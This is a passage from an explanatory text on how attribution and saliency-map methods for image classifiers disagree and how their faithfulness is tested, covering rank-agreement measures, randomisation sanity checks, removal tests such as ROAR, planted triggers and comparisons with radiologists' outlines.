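Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest attributions in each explanation, where "largest" ignores the sign. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of any chosen set of features, which can be all of them. Suppose two methods give these attributions to five superpixels of the lighthouse photograph:

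| Superpixel | Map A | Rank in A | Map B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Lamp | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Rocks | −0.20 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Sea | 0.10 | 4 | −0.05 | 5 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 2 |

With k = 4, both maps have the tower, the lamp and the rocks in their top four. The tower and the rocks also have the same rank in both, but the rocks have opposite signs. For the rank correlation, the differences in rank are 0, 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. The formula for n features without ties is

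rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The last column of the next table shows what Krishna and colleagues found for LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs.

| Measure | What it counts | Maps A and B | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that appears in both maps | 0.75 | 0.954 |
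| Rank agreement | the same, with equal rank | 0.50 | 0.848 |
| Sign agreement | the same, with equal sign | 0.50 | 0.922 |
| Signed rank agreement | the same, with equal rank and sign | 0.25 | 0.819 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the whole order | 0.30 | 0.898 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs in the same order | 0.60 | 0.930 |

Krishna and colleagues call a disagreement non-trivial if the rank correlation is below 0.5 or any of the other measures is below 0.75. Maps A and B score exactly 0.75 on feature agreement and fall below the threshold on every other measure. Their feature agreement could not have been lower, because any two sets of four out of five features share at least three. High feature agreement therefore means little when there are few features to choose from.

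Rank agreement, by contrast, is too strict, because it treats a lamp ranked two places lower in one map the same as a lamp ranked fifty places lower. Krishna and colleagues also tried a version that gives partial credit when the ranks are close, which would raise the value for maps A and B from 0.5 to 0.625.

### Close agreement on superpixels, almost none on pixels

The classifier was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and the images were 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, where people have outlined the objects. For LIME and KernelSHAP, the researchers used the outlined objects as superpixels. These outlines separate whole objects from each other and the background, so many pictures have only a handful of features. The two methods also fit the same kind of formula to the same kind of altered copies. Their close agreement shows that they seldom differ about whether, say, a dog or a sofa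 matters more. They might still disagree on 50 small superpixels, where LIME can change with the random seed alone.

For the gradient-based methods, each pixel was a feature. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and the correlations for other pairs were little higher. Some of these methods agree well on other data. On tables of numbers, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, and between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients for models that use brain scans. In one configuration, however, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.35.

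On images, the study did not compare a gradient-based method with a perturbation-based one. The size of the features changed along with the methods, so the gap between 0.898 and 0.001 doesn't show that perturbation-based methods are more consistent. Sarpong and Commey summarise the study as showing median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable, but this summary leaves out how much the image results differed.

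### Why pixel correlations come out so low

Random speckle can give two maps a low pixel-by-pixel correlation even if they nearly match when compared region by region. Suppose each map is a shared pattern plus its own noise, which is twice as strong as the pattern. The correlation between the maps is then 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2. If we average both maps over blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, the size of a Grad-CAM cell, the variance of the noise falls by a factor of 1,024. A pattern that is uniform within each block is unchanged, so the correlation rises to 0.996.

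Ranking makes the problem worse, because most pixels in a typical map have attributions near zero and their order is close to random. For example, two maps of 100 pixels might agree on one bright pixel with a value of 1, while the other 99 contain unrelated noise of about 0.01. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the values rather than the ranks, is about 0.99, but the rank correlation is about 0.03.

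*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) raises this objection to rank correlation in research on text and recommends Pearson correlation instead. *Challenging the Black Box* (2024) uses Pearson correlation to compare maps from image classifiers in agriculture and forestry. This measure is closer to what a viewer sees, but it can overstate how well the maps agree, since a single shared pixel produces almost all of the 0.99 correlation in the example.

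Two maps can also correlate poorly because they treat signs differently. If one program keeps the signs of the attributions +4, −5, +1 and 0 and another takes absolute values, the rank correlation between the two versions is −0.2, although both come from the same calculation. Integrated Gradients can also flip signs, because it multiplies each averaged derivative by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With an average colour as the baseline, that difference is negative for every pixel darker than average. If this happens for about half of the pixels, the signed correlation with SmoothGrad could vanish even where both methods give large attributions to the same pixels. This may partly explain why the correlation is only 0.001. Two heatmaps that show absolute values could then look much more alike than one would expect from such a low correlation.

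### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM usually stops at the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients goes back to the pixels. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) consider comparing the two methods this way unfair, because Grad-CAM has the much easier task of explaining only the last part of the network. They computed each method's maps at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. To apply Integrated Gradients to a later layer, the software uses that layer's feature maps as the input instead of the image.

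Each test image was a grid of four photographs from different classes. The network had classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence when shown it alone. The localisation score was the share of a map's positive attribution that fell on the photograph of the class being explained. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25.

When computed at the input pixels, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients placed positive attributions outside the correct photograph nearly as readily as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, they did about as well as Grad-CAM, which itself did poorly at early layers. The same trend appeared in seven convolutional networks. Much of the apparent difference between these methods therefore comes from how much of the network they cover.

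For a ResNet, simple algebra predicts this result. The class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the last feature maps, so gradient times input multiplies each feature map by the weight Grad-CAM gives it. Summing these products gives the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers because the gradient is constant along the path.

Blurring can have a similar effect to moving to a later layer. When Rao and colleagues heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps of a VGG19 network, the maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did. The rank correlation between the two methods' localisation scores, not between the maps themselves, rose from 0.3 to 0.78, so the methods now tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

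Blurring gradient-times-input maps helped for VGG19 but not for networks with batch normalisation, which re-centres the numbers between layers around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that the re-centring scrambles the signs of the contributions, so averaging over neighbouring pixels no longer separates positive from negative regions. They checked this by adding batch normalisation to a VGG19, and blurring no longer helped.

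*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), an earlier version of this research, did compare gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on images. It reports the rank correlations between the methods' localisation scores for a VGG11 network. When all maps were computed at the pixels, methods that pass signals backwards to the input correlated moderately to strongly with methods that alter the image. Grad-CAM and its relatives correlated poorly with both groups, but much better when they used the last layer.

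*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reports that the methods did not consistently agree on which mosaics of ImageNet photographs were easy to explain, although some of them did agree on pictures of similar breeds of mountain dog. So an image that is hard for one method to explain may be easy for another. Neither comparison measures how far an occlusion map and a gradient map of the same photograph overlap, which is what a user with both maps would want to know.

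### How practitioners settle a disagreement

Krishna and colleagues ran a second study with 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. Twelve had also taken part in the interviews. The participants saw pairs of explanations for a network that uses seven features, such as age and number of previous crimes, to predict whether a criminal defendant gets a high or low risk score. If they thought the two explanations disagreed, they said which one they would rely on.

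Participants answered that it depends in 38% of these cases. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, for example that a newer paper had shown improvements. Another 32% were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

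None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the network, and going by intuition favours plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful.

Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered disagreements between explanations in it. Seven of the 14 used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or one with good documentation. Five had no clear way of resolving the disagreements, and some of them hoped that researchers would provide one. The other two proposed measuring how faithful the explanations were. The sample is small, and the test used tabular data rather than images, although 11 of the 19 also worked with images. But the participants had at least a year's experience in data science and were recruited through explainable-AI groups, so people without that background are unlikely to have better methods.

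### Retrained copies of one network

A single method can also produce different maps for the same photograph and predicted class. One cause is that a network starts with random settings and is trained on images in random order, so two training runs produce different networks even if the design and data are identical.

In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of a ResNet-18 on ten classes of everyday photographs. The copies were almost equally good, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, the researchers averaged the 30 maps pixel by pixel, giving a mean map μ, and computed how much each pixel varied, giving a map of standard deviations σ. They then divided the overall size of the one by that of the other:

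signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where ‖μ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A ratio of 1 means that the part common to all copies is as large as the part that varies. If we measure the size of a map by its squared values, the common part makes up a share of SNR²/(1 + SNR²), which the last column gives.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Common share |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 85% |
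| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 1.17 | 58% |
| LIME | 1.00 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 33% |
| SmoothGrad (of Integrated Gradients) | 0.68 | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 30% |
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 26% |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 13% |

By this measure, about three quarters of a plain gradient map depends on which copy of the network was trained. In one example, an image of a golf ball, the area marked in a single copy's map hardly overlapped with the area marked in the mean map. Woerl and colleagues picked such examples by hand to show how large the variation can be, so the examples aren't typical. Giving all copies the same starting settings reduced the variation only a little, because the random order of the training images still made the copies diverge.

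Grad-CAM's lead may be smaller than it looks. Its standard maps contain no negative values, which raises the mean whether or not the maps agree. Maps filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.73, higher than the ratio for any method in the table other than Grad-CAM. Woerl and colleagues also compared maps using the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns, and got a similar ranking except that LIME did somewhat worse. This suggests that Grad-CAM's advantage is partly real, but they checked only four images.

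Equally accurate copies may recognise a dog by different features, in which case faithful maps should differ. Woerl and colleagues think both this and background noise contribute to the variation. They suggest that SHAP may vary most because it picks out what is specific to each copy.

Their remedy is to average the maps of many copies, which improves the ratio by a factor of the square root of the number of copies, or about 5.5 for 30 copies. This suits their purpose of learning from a classifier what distinguishes, say, treatable from untreatable tumours. It doesn't help a doctor who wants to know why the hospital's classifier gave a certain answer, because the average describes a family of classifiers rather than that particular one.

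### Slightly changed images

Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can also change the map, even when the predicted class stays the same. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou constructed tiny changes that altered maps drastically. The same year, Dombrowski and colleagues made the map resemble a picture they had chosen.

This is possible because a change to an image can greatly alter the derivatives of a class score while barely altering the score itself, as with the speckle in plain gradient maps. An attacker searches for such changes deliberately, since they won't turn up by chance in ordinary photographs. They matter when somebody has a reason to deceive, such as a company that wants to hide from an auditor what its classifier relies on.

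Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network so that its scores stayed the same. Suppose a network gives a pixel of brightness x the score 2x. A second network receives every image with 1 added to each pixel and subtracts 2 at the end, so its score is 2(x + 1) − 2, which is also 2x. For x = 0.5, both networks have a score of 1 and a derivative of 2. But gradient times input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the first network and 2 × 1.5 = 3 for the second. Integrated Gradients has the same problem if its baseline stays at zero, but not if the baseline shifts with the images. How software codes brightness can therefore change a map without changing how the network classifies images.

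Ordinary variations are more relevant to most users. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, flipped, shifted and rotated images and changed their brightness, contrast or sharpness. They had trained the networks with the same kinds of changes, so the networks had learned to ignore them. If the predicted class stayed the same, the map should have too, apart from moving with a flipped or shifted object. They defined a method's consistency as the average structural similarity of its maps in these cases.

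A method could get perfect consistency by drawing the same blob on every image. Daroya and colleagues therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much the map changes when the prediction changes or when the network is still learning. Their overall score combines the two:

COSE = 2 × consistency × sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A fixed blob has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its score is 0. The researchers tested seven methods on four network designs and five sets of images. Grad-CAM had the highest average score at 64.7%, ahead of Blur Integrated Gradients (63.2%), which moves from a blurred image to the original, and standard Integrated Gradients (61.3%). LIME scored 60.1% and SmoothGrad 57.9%. Grad-CAM++ had the lowest average at 54.6%, although it differs from Grad-CAM only in how it weights the feature maps.

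Grad-CAM was also the most consistent method, but its large blobs were a handicap on photographs of 200 bird species, where small details matter. With a ResNet-50, it scored 44.0% on these photographs, against 60.1% for Integrated Gradients.

Daroya and colleagues conclude that most methods explain vision transformers better than convolutional networks. The averages support this, but they depend heavily on the older ResNet-50. With Grad-CAM++, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt scored higher than both transformers on all five sets of images. The score also assumes that if the predicted class stays the same, the classifier's reasons do too. But a classifier might well recognise a bird by its colour in a bright picture and by its outline in a dark one, and a faithful map would then score lower.

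### Stability depends on the method and on the measure

In July 2026, Elangovan and Ting published the chest X-ray comparison in which LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ ranked three networks differently by stability. A manufacturer could therefore pick whichever method makes its product look stable. All three networks separated the classes almost equally well, with an area under the curve above 0.99 (1 is perfect), so the usual performance figures would not reveal the difference in stability. The two methods disagreed most on X-rays of COVID-19, where the average overlap between InceptionV3's earlier and later maps was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

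Their own results suggest that the measure matters as much as the method. Besides the overlap of the marked areas, they report the Pearson correlation between the earlier and later maps:

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
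| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

With both methods, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network by correlation but the least stable by overlap, and Elangovan and Ting describe it as a failure. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest overlap and the lowest correlation.

These results can occur together because the overlap counts all pixels above 20% of the scale as equally marked. The overlap also rises with the size of the marked areas, so two unrelated maps that each mark a random 80% of the image have an expected overlap of about 0.67. A claim about stability therefore has to specify both the measure and the method.

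The comparison also has a weakness that no measure could fix. The researchers froze most of each network in the earlier phase of training and let more of it change in the later phase. The networks may therefore have come to rely on different parts of the X-rays, in which case the maps should have changed.

### Training a network to have steadier maps

Most attempts to stabilise maps change the method, as SmoothGrad does. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, changed the network instead. They start from a network with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), whose gradient is H′(w · x) × w. If the image changes slightly, the gradient changes by at most

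max |H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖change in the image‖

H″ describes how sharply the function H bends, so the maps of a gently curved function are stable. The formula sets no limit for a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so it is more a motivation than a guarantee for the networks people use.

Adversarial training, which produced the robust networks that Bansal and colleagues tested, made gradient maps sparser in these experiments too. It also made the maps change less when the researchers added noise to the images. But it raised relative output stability, a measure of how much the map changes relative to the class scores, for which lower values are better. Bhusal and colleagues therefore added a step that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training.

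They also asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from 1 to 5. The students did not know which network a map came from. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and from a set of clothing pictures.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
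| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Rating: enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Rating: trust in the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Blurring made the maps even steadier under noise, but it recovered only part of the loss in relative output stability. In the main results, the ordinary network still had the best relative output stability for both methods on all three sets of images. The error rate also rose from under 4% to about 33% on ImageNette, the set of everyday photographs that Woerl and colleagues used, and few developers would accept that increase for tidier maps.

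The students commented on how plausible the maps looked, calling the ordinary network's maps too noisy and praising the blurred network's maps for matching the object better. The students also gave higher trust ratings to the classifications of the two adversarially trained networks, which were about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on both of the study's image sets.

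## Tests of whether a map reflects the model

When two maps of the same photograph disagree, researchers can't compare them with the correct map, because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary classifier. They rely on indirect tests instead. They randomise the network and see whether its maps change, or remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes. They also build special cases in which they know what the network relies on, and they compare maps with regions that experts have marked.

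### Randomising the network

A map that explains a network should at least change when everything the network has learned is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps meet this requirement in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a map for a trained network, replaced the settings of the top layer with random numbers and computed the map again. They then randomized the lower layers in turn until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for an Inception network trained on ImageNet.

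The other test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trains a network on images whose labels have been shuffled. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels, and the one in the paper classified more than 95% of its training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. If a map of a CT scan stays the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

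Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests, because on one measure, the structural similarity index, its maps for the Inception network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

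Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape after several steps of randomization. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Maps from two unrelated networks can be highly correlated or uncorrelated, depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs. Suppose a white digit fills 20 of 100 pixels, the black background has the value 0, and the two networks have completely unrelated derivatives. Gradient times input gives both maps a zero at the same 80 pixels, so the rank correlation of the absolute values is about 0.98, entirely because of the image. With signs, the expected correlation is 0.

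Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the randomisation test if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found a correlation near zero between maps made before and after randomising only the last layer. But heatmaps usually show absolute values, so a viewer could still mistake the map of a random network for a real explanation.

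### Why guided backpropagation behaves like an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. To see why, they analysed a network that applies a single filter across the image, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds up the outputs to get the score. The derivative of the score with respect to a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that multiply that pixel at positions where the ReLU is on.

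A saliency map can mark an edge even when the filter is untrained. For example, an untrained filter might multiply each pixel's left neighbour by −1, the pixel itself by 0.5 and its right neighbour by 1, then add the products and pass the result through a ReLU. The map shows the derivative of the summed ReLU outputs with respect to each pixel. If the brightness along a row of pixels drops from 0.9 to 0.2, every derivative away from the drop is 0.5. At the drop, two ReLUs switch off, and the four nearest pixels get derivatives of 1.5, 1, −1 and −0.5.

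In a deep network, guided backpropagation combines many such patterns into outlines. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed in 2018 that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation and deconvolution partly reconstruct the input image, including in networks with random weights.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that many methods with modified backward passes produced maps that did not depend on the later layers. These methods included several forms of relevance propagation, but not DeepLIFT. They attribute this partly to repeated multiplication by positive numbers, which makes different signals alike. Suppose each layer turns a signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). If "dog" starts as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0, 1), three layers turn them into (14, 13) and (13, 14), so their maps would look nearly identical. Negative weights can keep the signals different, so methods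 that discard them risk producing similar maps for different classes.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM essentially edge detectors. Later experiments show that this description is too strong, though it is a fair warning to readers of heatmaps.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

A map can stay the same for a good reason. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had therefore distorted the results. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what it sees:

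- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. It reached about 77%.

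In their examples, guided backpropagation now marked the object that determined the label, and its maps clearly differed from those of the random network. Plain gradients did the same. On this evidence, guided backpropagation does depend on the network to some extent.

However, the examples don't show that it works for ordinary classifiers. A network that only names the espresso can learn to suppress the baboon in its early layers, but a network with a thousand classes needs filters for both, so an outline of both may appear whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Yona and Greenfeld conclude only that the test is too weak a basis for choosing between the two methods.

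Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test as a ranking. Some of them helped invent relevance propagation, which scores poorly on it, but their mathematical points don't depend on that. The structural similarity of two patches A and B is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C_1) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C_1)] × [(2σ_AB + C_2) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C_2)]

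where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C_1 and C_2 are small constants. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is zero on average. With variances of 0.04 and the usual C_2 of 0.0009, the second factor is about 0.01, so the maps count as almost completely different. A method that draws random dots would get a nearly perfect score, and methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients, have an unfair advantage.

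A network with randomised layers can also keep some of its original behaviour. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16, uniform areas such as a lake remained unimportant, because the untouched lower layers barely responded to them. In a ResNet, shortcuts carry signals past each block of layers. Randomising one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

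Strong signals also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and one group's values are three times as large as the other's. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it only about 10% of the time. Regions of the image that strongly excite the lower layers are therefore likely to dominate the map before and after randomisation.

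Binder and colleagues sensibly conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that a larger change is not a better result. Used this way, the test still counts against guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs, but it gives no reason to prefer a speckled gradient map to a smoother one.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) tries to repair the test in two ways. The first version uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. The second measures how much more complex the map becomes once the whole network is random, instead of comparing the two maps directly. A pure noise map is equally complex before and after, so it would no longer score well, and neither would an edge detector. The second version assumes that a random network should have a more scattered map than a trained one. That is plausible for gradients, but it would put a trained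 network that uses evidence from all over the picture at a disadvantage.

### Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest

Unlike randomisation tests, removal tests use only the trained network. The best-known one, called deletion or pixel flipping, replaces pixels from highest to lowest attribution and records the class probability after each step. A low area under the resulting curve means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is better.

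In the lighthouse example, the probability is 0.9 with both the tower and lamp visible, 0.5 with only the tower, 0.3 with only the lamp and 0.1 with neither. If a map ranks the tower first, deletion lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1. If we count the two regions as equal steps, the average height of this curve is 0.4. The average for a map that ranks the lamp first is 0.5. For insertion, the averages are 0.5 with the tower first and 0.4 with the lamp first, so the map that ranks the tower first does better on both tests.

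Binder and colleagues used a gentler form of deletion. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest attributions, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy, which keeps the colours but removes texture. On average over 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. The randomisation test gave almost the opposite result.

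Both results can be right. Guided backpropagation tends to mark the outlines and texture of the main object, and blurring these makes most classifiers perform worse. An edge detector might therefore also do well in this test, although it uses no information about the classifier. A good removal score shows that the marked pixels matter to the network, but it doesn't show that the method used information from the network to find them.

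The probability may fall only because a photograph full of holes is so unusual, a problem shared by the perturbation-based methods. To deal with this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The test removes the highest-ranked pixels from all images and trains a new network on what is left. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), which applied the test to its own maps, explains that the new network's accuracy should drop sharply if the maps found the important parts.

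The new network was trained on images with missing pixels, so the gaps don't confuse it. Retraining makes a large difference. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, a retrained ResNet-50 still classified more than 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Many popular methods did no better than this random choice of pixels. Only two did better, and both combine the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

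These results are weaker evidence against the maps than they seem, because ROAR measures how much information the remaining pixels contain, not what the original network used. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by the left ear alone, and a faithful map marks that ear. After the ear is removed, the new network learns to use the right ear, so accuracy stays high and the map appears to have failed. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If a map traces a lighthouse exactly, the new network can learn to recognise the lighthouse-shaped hole.

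Removal tests that skip retraining run the classifier on unnatural images, while those that retrain, such as ROAR, give results about a different network. For a user who wants to know about a particular classifier, deletion with several kinds of replacement therefore seems more relevant than ROAR.

### Planting the right answer

Some researchers avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the network relies on. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in image classifiers. Each trigger was a small patch, a visual style or a natural object that made the network output a label the researchers had chosen. If a patch makes the network label a photograph of a street "frog", a map for "frog" should mark the patch.

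Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on this task. The methods often failed to mark the trigger even though they were given images that contained it, an advantage that an inspector looking for an unknown fault would not have.

A trigger test gives stronger evidence than a removal test because the correct answer is known. But a trigger is an unusual clue, a compact shortcut that overrides everything else in the picture, while ordinary classification combines many weak clues. Success with triggers would not prove that a method handles weak clues well, but failure would count strongly against it.

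Rao and colleagues designed a test, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph in a grid separately and each class score depends on only one photograph. Any attribution outside that photograph is wrong, since those pixels can't affect the score. In their ordinary grid test, such attribution might be correct, because the network might really have used a neighbouring photograph.

Plain gradients always pass this test, because the derivative of a score is zero wherever there is no connection to it, but Grad-CAM can fail. Suppose the grid has two photographs and the score depends only on the left one. A feature map has a value of 4 on the left and 6 on the right, and the derivatives are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, so its heatmap shows 2 on the left and 3 on the right. The heatmap is therefore brightest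 over the photograph that had no influence on the score. LayerCAM instead multiplies each value by its own derivative, which gives 4 on the left and 0 on the right.

This reverses the ranking in the ordinary grid test, where gradient-based methods did poorly at the pixels and Grad-CAM did well at the last layer. But passing DiFull is weak evidence that a method is good. Guided backpropagation also passes, because no signal reaches the disconnected photographs, yet it may still draw the same outline of the connected photograph for every class.

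### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Many users in medicine care whether a heatmap marks the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings. One group of radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and a second group did the same to show how well radiologists agree. Of the seven methods, Grad-CAM generally matched the reference best, but all did significantly worse than the second group. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

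*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) compared eight saliency methods with networks trained to locate disease. The comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every diseased pixel above every healthy one.

| | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate the disease |
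|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

They also randomised the classifiers. Five of the eight methods failed this test on X-rays of collapsed lungs, and two failed it on X-rays of pneumonia. Another criterion was whether the maps stayed similar after retraining, and every method failed at least one of the criteria. For locating disease, they recommend networks trained for detection or outlining.

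That advice is sound, but low overlap doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. The locating networks learned from marked regions, while a classifier learns only from labels for whether the disease is present. It can use any clue that predicts the disease, such as the chest drain that patients with a collapsed lung often have. If the classifier relies on the drain, a faithful map would mark the drain and miss the radiologist's outline.

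A map can also score poorly because the classifier does badly on that particular image. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the classifier was more confident. This fits the idea that some bad maps are accurate pictures of a network that hasn't found the disease, though it doesn't prove it. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also lowers scores, because it can't trace a finding smaller than one cell.

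### Measures that disagree with one another

The choice of measure matters unless all measures capture the same quality. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 measures on nine explanation methods and three dummy maps that explain nothing: random noise, the output of an edge detector, and a bright blob in the middle of the picture. A measure of faithfulness should rank all three dummy maps last.

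The study used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks, and 2,000 small CIFAR-10 images with a third. None of the six faithfulness measures consistently ranked the dummy maps last. With the ResNet-50 networks, pixel flipping gave random noise a good rank. One measure, which checks whether the probability rises steadily as pixels reappear in order of attribution, ranked the central blob best on one set of images and worst on the other.

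Noise probably does well in pixel flipping because black dots scattered over a whole photograph disrupt the network faster than one black patch of the same total size. Stassin and colleagues note that speckled gradient maps have an advantage for a similar reason, and suggest using such measures only to compare methods with similar-looking maps.

The value used to replace removed pixels also had a large effect. With white replacement pixels, the Kendall correlation between pixel flipping and the steady-rise measure was −0.67, meaning that the two measures put only about one in six pairs of methods in the same order. With uniformly filled pixels, the correlation was −0.01. Only one faithfulness measure, which removes patches rather than single pixels, ranked the methods similarly whatever the replacement.

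Other kinds of measure failed in more predictable ways. Random noise ranked well in the randomisation test, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. The central blob scored best for stability because it never changes. These measures can rule out a method but can't establish that its maps reflect the model.

Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, go further. They conclude from their experiments that the existing measures rest on hidden assumptions and don't allow a fair comparison between maps. They also find that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relations between classes or the effects of changes to the image. Their criticism of the measures fits well with the dummy maps. A test with a known answer is still useful, though, because it can show that a particular map is wrong.

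### Thirteen methods on eight networks

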